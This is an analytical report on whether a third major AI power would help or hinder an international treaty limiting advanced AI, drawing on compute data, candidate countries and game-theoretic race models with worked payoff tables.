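# How the Number of Major AI Powers Affects the Prospects for an International Treaty Limiting AI

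## What counts as an AI power and what a treaty would limit

A treaty limiting artificial intelligence would commit states to common limits on how far or how fast they develop the most advanced AI systems. No such treaty exists. Those who want one worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that building it too early risks human extinction, and that a halt works only if it covers every country, because less cautious countries would otherwise continue. But states also have a motive to hurry, because the first to have superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that possibility could set off an intense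 arms race, whose dangers include losing human control over AI.

So far the diplomacy has been between two states, the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks will focus on superintelligence.) The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the exchanges have no means of verification or enforcement and do not amount to arms control. Scholars who model the race mathematically also tend to assume two players. This leaves open whether two states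 that could agree to limit advanced AI could still do so if a third state were able to build it.

### Three ways of counting

An AI power is a state that can build AI at or near the most advanced level, or could do so within the life of a treaty. The definition includes future capability because treaties last for years and capability spreads. A count taken only at signing would miss a state that catches up later, and such a state could cause the treaty to collapse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside the treaty that is well behind until it acquires enough chips to match the largest project the treaty allows. The fastest construction of a leading data centre to date took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members leave at four months' notice so that they can stay ahead of the newcomer.

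Two other numbers are often confused with the number of AI powers. The first is the number of states that a treaty needs as members because the others would not find restraint worthwhile or workable without them. The second is the number of states that could block the treaty, meaning defeat its purpose by building what it forbids or supplying someone who will. This report uses "party" for a state that has joined the treaty and "holdout" for one that stays outside but could build or supply what the treaty limits.

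The number of AI powers can differ from the number of states a treaty needs as members and the number that can block it. Suppose two states train the most advanced models. A third trains none but makes the chips that both rely on. A fourth has neither laboratories nor chip factories but hosts large data centres, which it could rent to anybody. Only the first two are AI powers, but the treaty needs three members because nobody can keep track of new chips without the chip maker's help. All four states can block the treaty, since the host could take in a forbidden project, although the other three may be able to dissuade it by withholding chips and trade, even if it never signs.

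Alliances complicate the count again. If the chip maker follows one of the two AI powers in everything, the negotiation has two sides, however many states take part. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) counts this way, treating the United States and its allies as one potential builder of superintelligence and China as the other. Finke assumes that all the members of NATO sign along with China, which makes more than thirty signatures but perhaps only two blocs. Counting by bloc is fair only as long as the allies act together. Having fewer sides may make a bargain simpler to reach, but it may also make a single offender harder to punish. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a standard statement of the theory of cooperation between states, observes that under the alliances of 1914 retaliation against one member amounted to retaliation against all.

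### What a treaty might limit

Most proposals start from compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. A treaty could cap the compute used for training, the long computation that produces a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The cap is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations to train. Finke notes that even a low cap would not freeze progress, since better data and algorithms can produce more capable models with the same compute.

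A treaty could also limit who holds the chips, where, and in what quantity. The same draft would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip) outside monitored buildings. A set of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also ban some research, chiefly on algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

Limits on the deployment, or use, of AI do not restrict its development. In November 2026, Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that this would not affect the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from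 the talks contains the agreement.

The number of states a treaty needs to cover depends on which of these limits it sets. A cap on very large training runs concerns only the few states that can afford them. Controls on chips also involve the states that manufacture chips or host data centres. A research ban has to cover every country with capable researchers, since they may need little equipment to develop a better algorithm. Rules on use have to cover the most states, especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A treaty between two states could therefore be adequate for capping training runs but nearly useless for regulating use.

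### What a treaty has to accomplish

Whatever a treaty limits, it must first deal with the incentive to race. If the others hold back, each party must be better off holding back too than pressing ahead. The parties must then agree on terms, and equal limits suit a state that is behind better than one that is ahead. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats joining a treaty as a separate decision from staying in one. By its calculations, even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may gain from joining if it thinks catastrophe is likely enough and does not value victory too highly. If those conditions do not hold, the state that is behind can offer concessions to the leader.

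In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute most failures to control arms to a trade-off in verification: inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. They find this trade-off in the great-power arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

A treaty also has to punish cheating. Some proposals would let the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop a violator's work. Finke plans for the less favourable case, in which a violator mainly loses its reputation. Lastly, the treaty has to include the necessary states. Oye compares this to a strategic embargo, where a single supplier that defects can give the target the technology that everyone else has denied it.

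A third AI power might make some of these tasks easier and others harder. For instance, it might contribute useful intelligence to verification but make acceptable terms harder to find.

### The games behind the argument

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, although one friend would have preferred the other shop. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be disappointing even though it is stable.

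*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the idea to two states developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each state chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop the technology receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of disaster.

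Some invented numbers make the result visible. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. With a low cost of disaster, c = 1, the expected payoffs are these (State 1's comes first in each cell):

| | State 2: baseline | State 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| State 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| State 1: accelerated | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. State 1 does better by accelerating whether State 2 is careful (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3), and the same is true for State 2. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful. An unenforced promise to be careful would not change this, because each state would break it.

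Now raise the cost of disaster to c = 3 and leave the rest alone:

| | State 2: baseline | State 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| State 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| State 1: accelerated | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A state that expects restraint from its rival now prefers restraint (6 against 5), and a state that expects acceleration prefers to accelerate (3 against 1). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration, and mistrust is the only danger. In general, the original dilemma becomes an assurance game when c exceeds the expected gain from a head start, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in this example.

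Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, because anything powerful enough to justify the race would also make it ruinous, through war, loss of control or the concentration of power at home. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a threshold for when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes an assurance game. If a government considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The argument depends on what governments believe, though, and a leader with the same values who puts the chance at 1 per cent is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

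In an assurance game, each state's best choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. Suppose State 1 thinks State 2 will hold back with probability q. In the second table, restraint is worth 6q + 1(1 − q) to State 1 and acceleration is worth 5q + 3(1 − q), so restraint is the better choice once q exceeds two thirds. Verification can therefore be imperfect and still suffice, as Katzke and Futerman stress, and the more the parties stand to lose from a race, the less certainty they need.

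Repetition can also get two states out of the prisoner's dilemma, without an outside enforcer, if they value future payoffs enough. Suppose they play the game in the first table every year, with no known end, and each holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates in every year after that. A state that cheats gets 7 instead of 6 for one year and 5 instead of 6 in every later year. If a state values a payoff next year at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, it gains 1 from cheating and loses δ + δ² + δ³ + ..., which equals δ/(1 − δ). It therefore does at least as well by holding back when δ is at least one half.

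Repeated interaction may do less to sustain cooperation on AI than on trade or military budgets. Oye points out that this reasoning requires each round to leave the structure of the game roughly unchanged, which a surprise attack, for example, does not do. Abraham and colleagues make a similar reservation, since their game ends when artificial general intelligence arrives. When they let states invest over repeated rounds, cooperation is easier to sustain if the breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. States that expect the breakthrough soon also expect few later rounds in which to punish defection.

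### Whether more players make cooperation harder

The usual view is that they do, and Oye gives three reasons for it. Common interests become harder to identify and negotiate. A larger group is more likely to include a state that is short-sighted, badly governed or unable to tell cooperation from cheating. And punishment loses its aim, since resuming the forbidden activity in answer to one cheat also hurts those who kept their word. The second table suggests how quickly confidence can drain away. If each of two rivals seems 80 per cent likely to hold back, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both do is 64 per cent, just under the two thirds that restraint required. (This assumes that one defector does as much damage as before.)

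Experimental evidence also suggests that cooperation declines as groups grow. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They held the main payoffs constant, so that cooperation required the same patience in every group, and they attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others would do. The participants were students, so the result may not carry over to governments. For AI races in particular, Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to leave less room for a moratorium, but they infer this from earlier work, not from their own model, which has only two players.

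It is not settled that more AI powers would make a treaty harder to reach. Martínez-Martínez and Normann also note that theory gives no general link between a group's size and how patient its members must be to cooperate, and in some standard models of competing firms, larger groups need less patience. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, count the number of players as one of several influences on cooperation, along with institutions, perceptions and links between issues. States can also reduce the number by negotiating in blocs or starting with a smaller group, although Oye warns that smaller agreements usually bring smaller gains and may provoke those left out. A third contender also lowers each state's chance of winning the race, which could make racing less attractive even as it gives each state one more rival to fear.

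## Who could become a third AI power, and how quickly

Only the United States and China clearly count as AI powers today. Segal's Council on Foreign Relations essay, *The AI Balance of Power*, says that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. GPU cluster performance is roughly the combined speed of the large groups of chips that train and run AI models. American developers produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese developers 15 and European developers 3. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, by Data Party THU, lists one each for Canada, France and Britain.

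Many notable models fall well short of the most advanced, and almost all of the most advanced come from the United States and China. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The two countries accounted for nearly all of it as of August 2026.

More recent estimates of where the chips are come from customs records and domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. (The American share has not necessarily fallen since 2025, because the older figure covers only large clusters.) China's share is the most uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they include only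 verified systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of leading AI compute at the end of 2025, but that excludes capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips, which may have made up a third of China's total.

China's position rests more on its models than on its hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, cost about $6.4 billion and has the computing power of some 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle is chips, since China has plenty of electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Chinese ones, so a site using Chinese chips would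 have about 40 per cent of the computing capacity of an Nvidia site with the same power supply.

### The candidates

The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, India, South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are all investing in their own AI, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). Most of them want enough domestic capacity to avoid depending wholly on Washington or Beijing, which costs much less than building the world's best model.

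South Korea probably has the broadest base of any single state on the list. It ranked third in notable AI models in 2025, it leads the world in AI patents per head, according to Stanford HAI, and its companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But it has far less compute than the United States.

Britain ranked third in AI spending by companies between 2013 and 2024, with $28 billion, far behind the United States ($471 billion) and China ($119 billion). It has people who can build advanced models, and many of them work at Google DeepMind in London. But Google is an American company, and it is unclear what the British government could make DeepMind do. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish what a country's companies supply from what happens on its territory, and warn that neither by itself gives a government control.

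France has its own AI developer in Mistral, a Paris company that released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in October 2026, as The Next Web reported. Public money has been scarce. By Stanford HAI's count, European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, of which France provided $320 million. France and Germany were once leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI describes their role in AI clusters as marginal. The European Union would be a stronger candidate than any of its members because it could combine Mistral with German capital and Dutch chip-making equipment. French and German leaders want to pool resources, but for now the Union's member governments have separate budgets and security policies.

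Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026 alone, so the Gulf plan is roughly a fifth of that amount. The Gulf states also depend on the United States for chips. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, advanced chips bound for the Emirates have needed an American licence unless only preapproved organisations are involved. War in the region could also slow construction.

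Japan has national computing projects and laboratories that publish open-weight models, according to Shimabukuro (2026), but little of the world's AI compute. India is also expanding its public computing. Talent features heavily in its policies, though Liu and Turobov caution that a government's plans are not evidence of industrial capacity. Russia looks the weakest of the usual candidates. It is missing from Al Majalla's list of states investing in their own AI, and the November rule makes it hard for Russian and Chinese companies to rent large amounts of advanced compute abroad.

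### States that control chips without leading in models

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge AI chip fabrication in 2025 at about 90 per cent, with South Korea at 6, the United States at 3 and China at 1. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need to print circuit patterns on silicon.

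Making AI chips takes more than fabrication. Epoch AI tracks three critical components: advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins several pieces of silicon into one processor, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. TSMC dominates wafers and packaging, and South Korean companies are leading makers of the memory. Japan's strength is less concentrated. Liu and Turobov divide the supply chain into 14 layers and find Japanese companies in a broad range of them, but with few positions in each.

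Their hold over chips gives these states far more power to obstruct or assist an AI power than to become one. Taiwan could in principle keep some of the chips it makes, but TSMC builds chips that other companies design and pay for, and Taiwan depends on the United States for its security. Under the November rule, manufacturers anywhere also need a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for designers in Israel. A new contender that designed its own chips would still need TSMC to make them and the US government to allow it.

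### How a follower could catch up

The simplest way to get compute is to buy chips, but in 2026 there are not enough of them. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, and new factories take years to build. Renting is quicker. Chinese companies have run models in Southeast Asian data centres since the first American chip controls of 2022, and Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that such arrangements could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. But someone else can cut off rented compute. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

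A state can also download an open-weight model, which takes hours and costs almost nothing. Such a model can be very capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input, for about $1,000 each. A state with some compute can train such a model further and skip the most expensive stage of development. But this does not teach it to produce the next model, and the developer does not have to share future work.

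Distillation means sending a stronger model large numbers of questions and training another model to answer in the same way. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months over China, but that distillation cuts this to about six and a half. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. A developer that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so distillation can make a state a close follower but not a leader.

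The same estimate gives a rough idea of how far behind a smaller contender would be. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If that rate held for larger gaps, a state with one hundredth of America's training compute would be about 22 months behind on its own, or 11 months with the same help from distillation. This extrapolation is generous to the small contender, which may also lack experienced researchers, and nobody has tested the relationship for a gap that large. Still, it suggests that a very large shortage of compute can cause a fairly modest delay.

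Finally, a follower can find cheaper ways to train models. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known example, competed with leading American models at a fraction of the training cost. Once leaders know of cheaper methods, they benefit too, and they have more chips to use them on. Cheaper methods therefore make it easier to match an old model, but not necessarily the newest one.

### How far behind the followers are

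Researchers usually measure a lag by finding when a leader's model first scored as well as a follower's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so it depends partly on the date of measurement. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

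Other measures give longer lags. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

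These figures compare open models with closed ones, and both countries have both kinds, so the figures don't measure how far behind a country is. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, but the leading closed models are also American. The figures also exclude private models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with these, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the public one.

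A released model is also weak evidence that its makers could have trained it without foreign help. Business Standard reports a former OpenAI researcher's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. If that is right, part of China's apparent ability depends on access that another government could withdraw. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the loss of rented compute, together with stronger defences against distillation, could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. The gap between using a model and being able to train one is even greater for a third state. A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro is three months behind in what it can use, but may be many years from being able to train such a model.

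### Will the field stay at two?

According to Segal, the gap between the leaders and everyone else will grow, and the middle powers will never close it, if better models keep requiring enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital and if advanced models can speed up AI research. The pace of construction supports this view. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a state took two years to match today's largest site, about as long as Huawei needed for its buildings at Horinger, the record at that rate would be nearly 11 times as high by the time it finished. If the state took four months, as the fastest construction to date did, the record would have risen by only about half, but few states could obtain the chips that quickly.

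The same reasoning could imply that there is only one AI power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

The argument that more countries could become AI powers rests on national spending and falling costs. China has come within months of the leader with a small fraction of the leader's compute, using methods that are partly public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training code. The economist Diane Coyle, cited by Al Majalla, argues that middle powers in Europe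 and the Gulf can avoid joining either camp. But a government can free itself from foreign suppliers with a model far less advanced than the best, so much national AI spending could achieve its goal without producing a third AI power.

While the race continues, the first view seems stronger. A treaty would change that by stopping the leaders from advancing. A state 22 months behind would then catch up in about 22 months if it kept up its own pace, and under a strict cap it could catch up far sooner. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach that limit in about a month. At 2025 prices those chips would cost around $30 million, which dozens of governments could afford. So unless the treaty also controlled chips, far more states could break such a cap than can compete in the race today.

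The American restrictions of November 2026 will provide some evidence about the race, since they remove help that Chinese developers may have relied on. If the Chinese lag is still three or four months at the end of 2027, compute matters less than the first view implies, and a third state has better prospects. If the lag has grown to nine months or more, even second place is hard to hold. A more direct sign of a third power would be a developer outside the United States and China that trained a model from scratch, on chips its own government could keep running, and came within six months of the leaders on private tests. It would have to repeat this with its next model, because distillation might explain a single success. A slower indicator, from customs data, is whether the 18 per cent of compute outside the two leading states grows, and whether local developers or foreign tenants are using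 it.

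## How an extra competitor changes the incentive to race

A third contender lowers each state's chance of winning the race but also gives it another rival to fear. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how these pressures balance for any number of competitors. Later models of AI races borrow heavily from this one, though many have only two players.

### A race among any number of teams

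In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

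A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − e to the others, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. By abandoning all precautions, a team can make up the largest possible gap in capability when μ is 1, but only a fifth of that gap when μ is 5.

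If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this uncertainty was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. With more teams, the top two are closer together, so a small boost is more likely to change the winner, but any given team is less likely to be the runner-up. These two effects cancel exactly when capabilities are evenly spread. Taking a win from a rival is worth se, because the team gets 1 instead of 1 − e if the AI works. The gain from lowering safety is therefore ε × se/μ.

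The cost is an extra risk ε of causing a disaster. It matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

With n teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en. When μ and e both equal 1, that probability is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five. If μ is larger than en, every team chooses complete safety. An extra competitor leaves the benefit of cutting corners unchanged but makes each team less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

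If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. It accepts this only if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams are added. When μ is no larger than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

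This table gives the probability of disaster for several cases:

| What teams know | μ | e | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| No capabilities | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All capabilities | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| Only their own | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

In the top row, the third team adds 17 percentage points to the risk of disaster, more than the fourth and fifth together. A third team can also make a safe race dangerous. If μ is 2, e is 1 and no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, two teams choose complete safety, but three teams run a 33 per cent risk of disaster.

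Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product, so reducing enmity by a third would fully offset the move from two teams to three. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, which is unrealistic for states. A third AI power allied with one of the others would probably add less danger than one hostile to both. Armstrong and colleagues consider merging teams the most useful way to reduce their number.

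These results describe a race without a treaty. The same assumptions can be used to estimate the incentive to break one, although Armstrong and colleagues do not make this calculation. Let μ and e be 1, and suppose that all teams have promised complete safety but one secretly cheats. Against one rival, the cheat's best safety level is about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. Against two rivals, its best level is about 0.70, which raises its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.44. Adding a third team therefore more than doubles the gain from cheating, before any punishment.

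### When more teams make the race safer

The bottom row of the table, where each team knows only its own capability, is an exception. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, but weak teams have little chance unless they reduce safety. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, each of two teams takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5. A disaster is possible only if both fall below that level, which has a probability of 9 per cent. Even then the winner takes some precautions, and the average risk is one third, so the overall probability of disaster is 3 per cent. With three teams, fiercer competition raises the cut-off to 2, but all three must fall below it. The probability of that is 6.4 per cent and the average risk is one quarter, so the overall probability of disaster is 1.6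 per cent.

Extra teams therefore make a weak winner less likely, but they also make moderately strong teams less careful. In this example the risk is lowest, at 1.25 per cent, with four teams and rises to 10 per cent with nine. The exception disappears if capability matters less and enmity is high. When μ and e both equal 1, the risk rises from 67 to 75 to 83 per cent, the same figures as when all capabilities are public.

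A move from two AI powers to three could reduce the danger if states kept their progress secret, did not hate one another and could gain little by neglecting safety. It would be odd to rely on this, because states that trust one another enough to have low enmity are also likely to know something about one another's progress. When capabilities are public, every extra team increases the danger at those same levels of enmity and gain from neglecting safety.

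### A third state that is far behind

Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability independently from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to be the best of three as the worst. This assumption doesn't fit the candidates for third AI power. They all have far less compute than the United States, and most have far less than China too.

When capabilities are public, a third state far behind the top two does not affect the risk of disaster, because the leader's safety level depends only on the gap between the top two. If μ and e are again 1 and the top two states have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70 per cent. Adding a third state with a capability of 0.2 does not change that risk, but adding one with a capability of 0.8 lowers the leader's safety level to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90 per cent. In the formulas, n is best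 read as the number of states close enough to win, rather than the number with national AI programmes.

The number of close competitors can change, and the leaders may misjudge it. If they wrongly believe that a third state is close, they have the same reason to hurry as if it were. A state that relies on distillation or open-weight models also advances when the leaders do. A treaty would let distant states catch up, so a third competitor that is irrelevant when the treaty is signed could be important five years later.

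### Whether a pause can be in each state's interest

Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose any level of safety, while a treaty may require a simpler choice between racing and pausing. Roussel and colleagues model that choice for two states. A state that pauses creates no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15 per cent risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be many times larger.

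If C is high enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If C is low, both race. In between, the result can be an assurance game, in which each state pauses if it expects the other to. A fourth situation is possible only if one state is ahead. The leader then pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give thresholds for C. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. Pausing becomes easier if losing is less bad. When the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

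Roussel and colleagues expected more players to leave less room for a pause, and extending the model supports this in a simple case. If three equally capable states divide the chances of winning by the same rule, a state that expects both others to pause will join them only if C is at least 2.5. With five states, the threshold is 3.1. A third state does not rule out a pause, however, and its effect could matter less than the size of the prize. With a winner's advantage of 0.7, the threshold for three states is only 1.4, which is lower than the threshold for two states when the winner takes all.

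For governments that take extinction seriously, C could easily exceed all these thresholds, because the loss from a catastrophe that destroyed the state might be far more than three times the gain from victory. The more important question may be what happens if one of the three refuses to pause at all.

### A danger that every state shares

Common sense suggests that a sufficiently terrible danger would stop states from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect. The model concerns two states near the end of a race, each deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the cost of a catastrophe to each state. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

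- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both payoffs because it harms both states no matter which one causes it. It therefore cancels out when a state compares them, and the state prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π.

In a hypothetical case where I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 1,000, each state wants to be first once the technology is worth 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 262.5. Between those values, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it also expects to lose by waiting. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger D widens it by raising the value at which deployment is worthwhile without changing the value at which states race.

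Tan argues that the result holds with more players because the catastrophe still appears in every player's payoff, but leaves the formal treatment to future work. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) writes the model for any number of participants but keeps Tan's formulas unchanged, so the number of participants does not affect when they race. Neither paper derives what a third state would do.

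The cancellation depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan's comparison assumes that the rival will deploy instead, with the same risk. Suppose the rival might also wait, and let r be the probability that somebody else deploys. Waiting then costs only r(1 − π)D on average, and deploying first is better when

πV > I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D.

If r is 1, the catastrophe does not affect the state's decision, as in Tan's model, and if r is 0, it counts in full. The danger deters a state only to the extent that the state can prevent it by waiting.

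Here the number of AI powers matters a great deal. Suppose a state thinks that each of its rivals will hold back with a probability of 80 per cent, independently of the others. With the numbers above, it will deploy first if the technology is worth more than these amounts:

| Rivals | Chance that all hold back | Value above which the state deploys |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 212.5 |
| Two | 64% | 172.5 |
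| Four | 41% | 115 |
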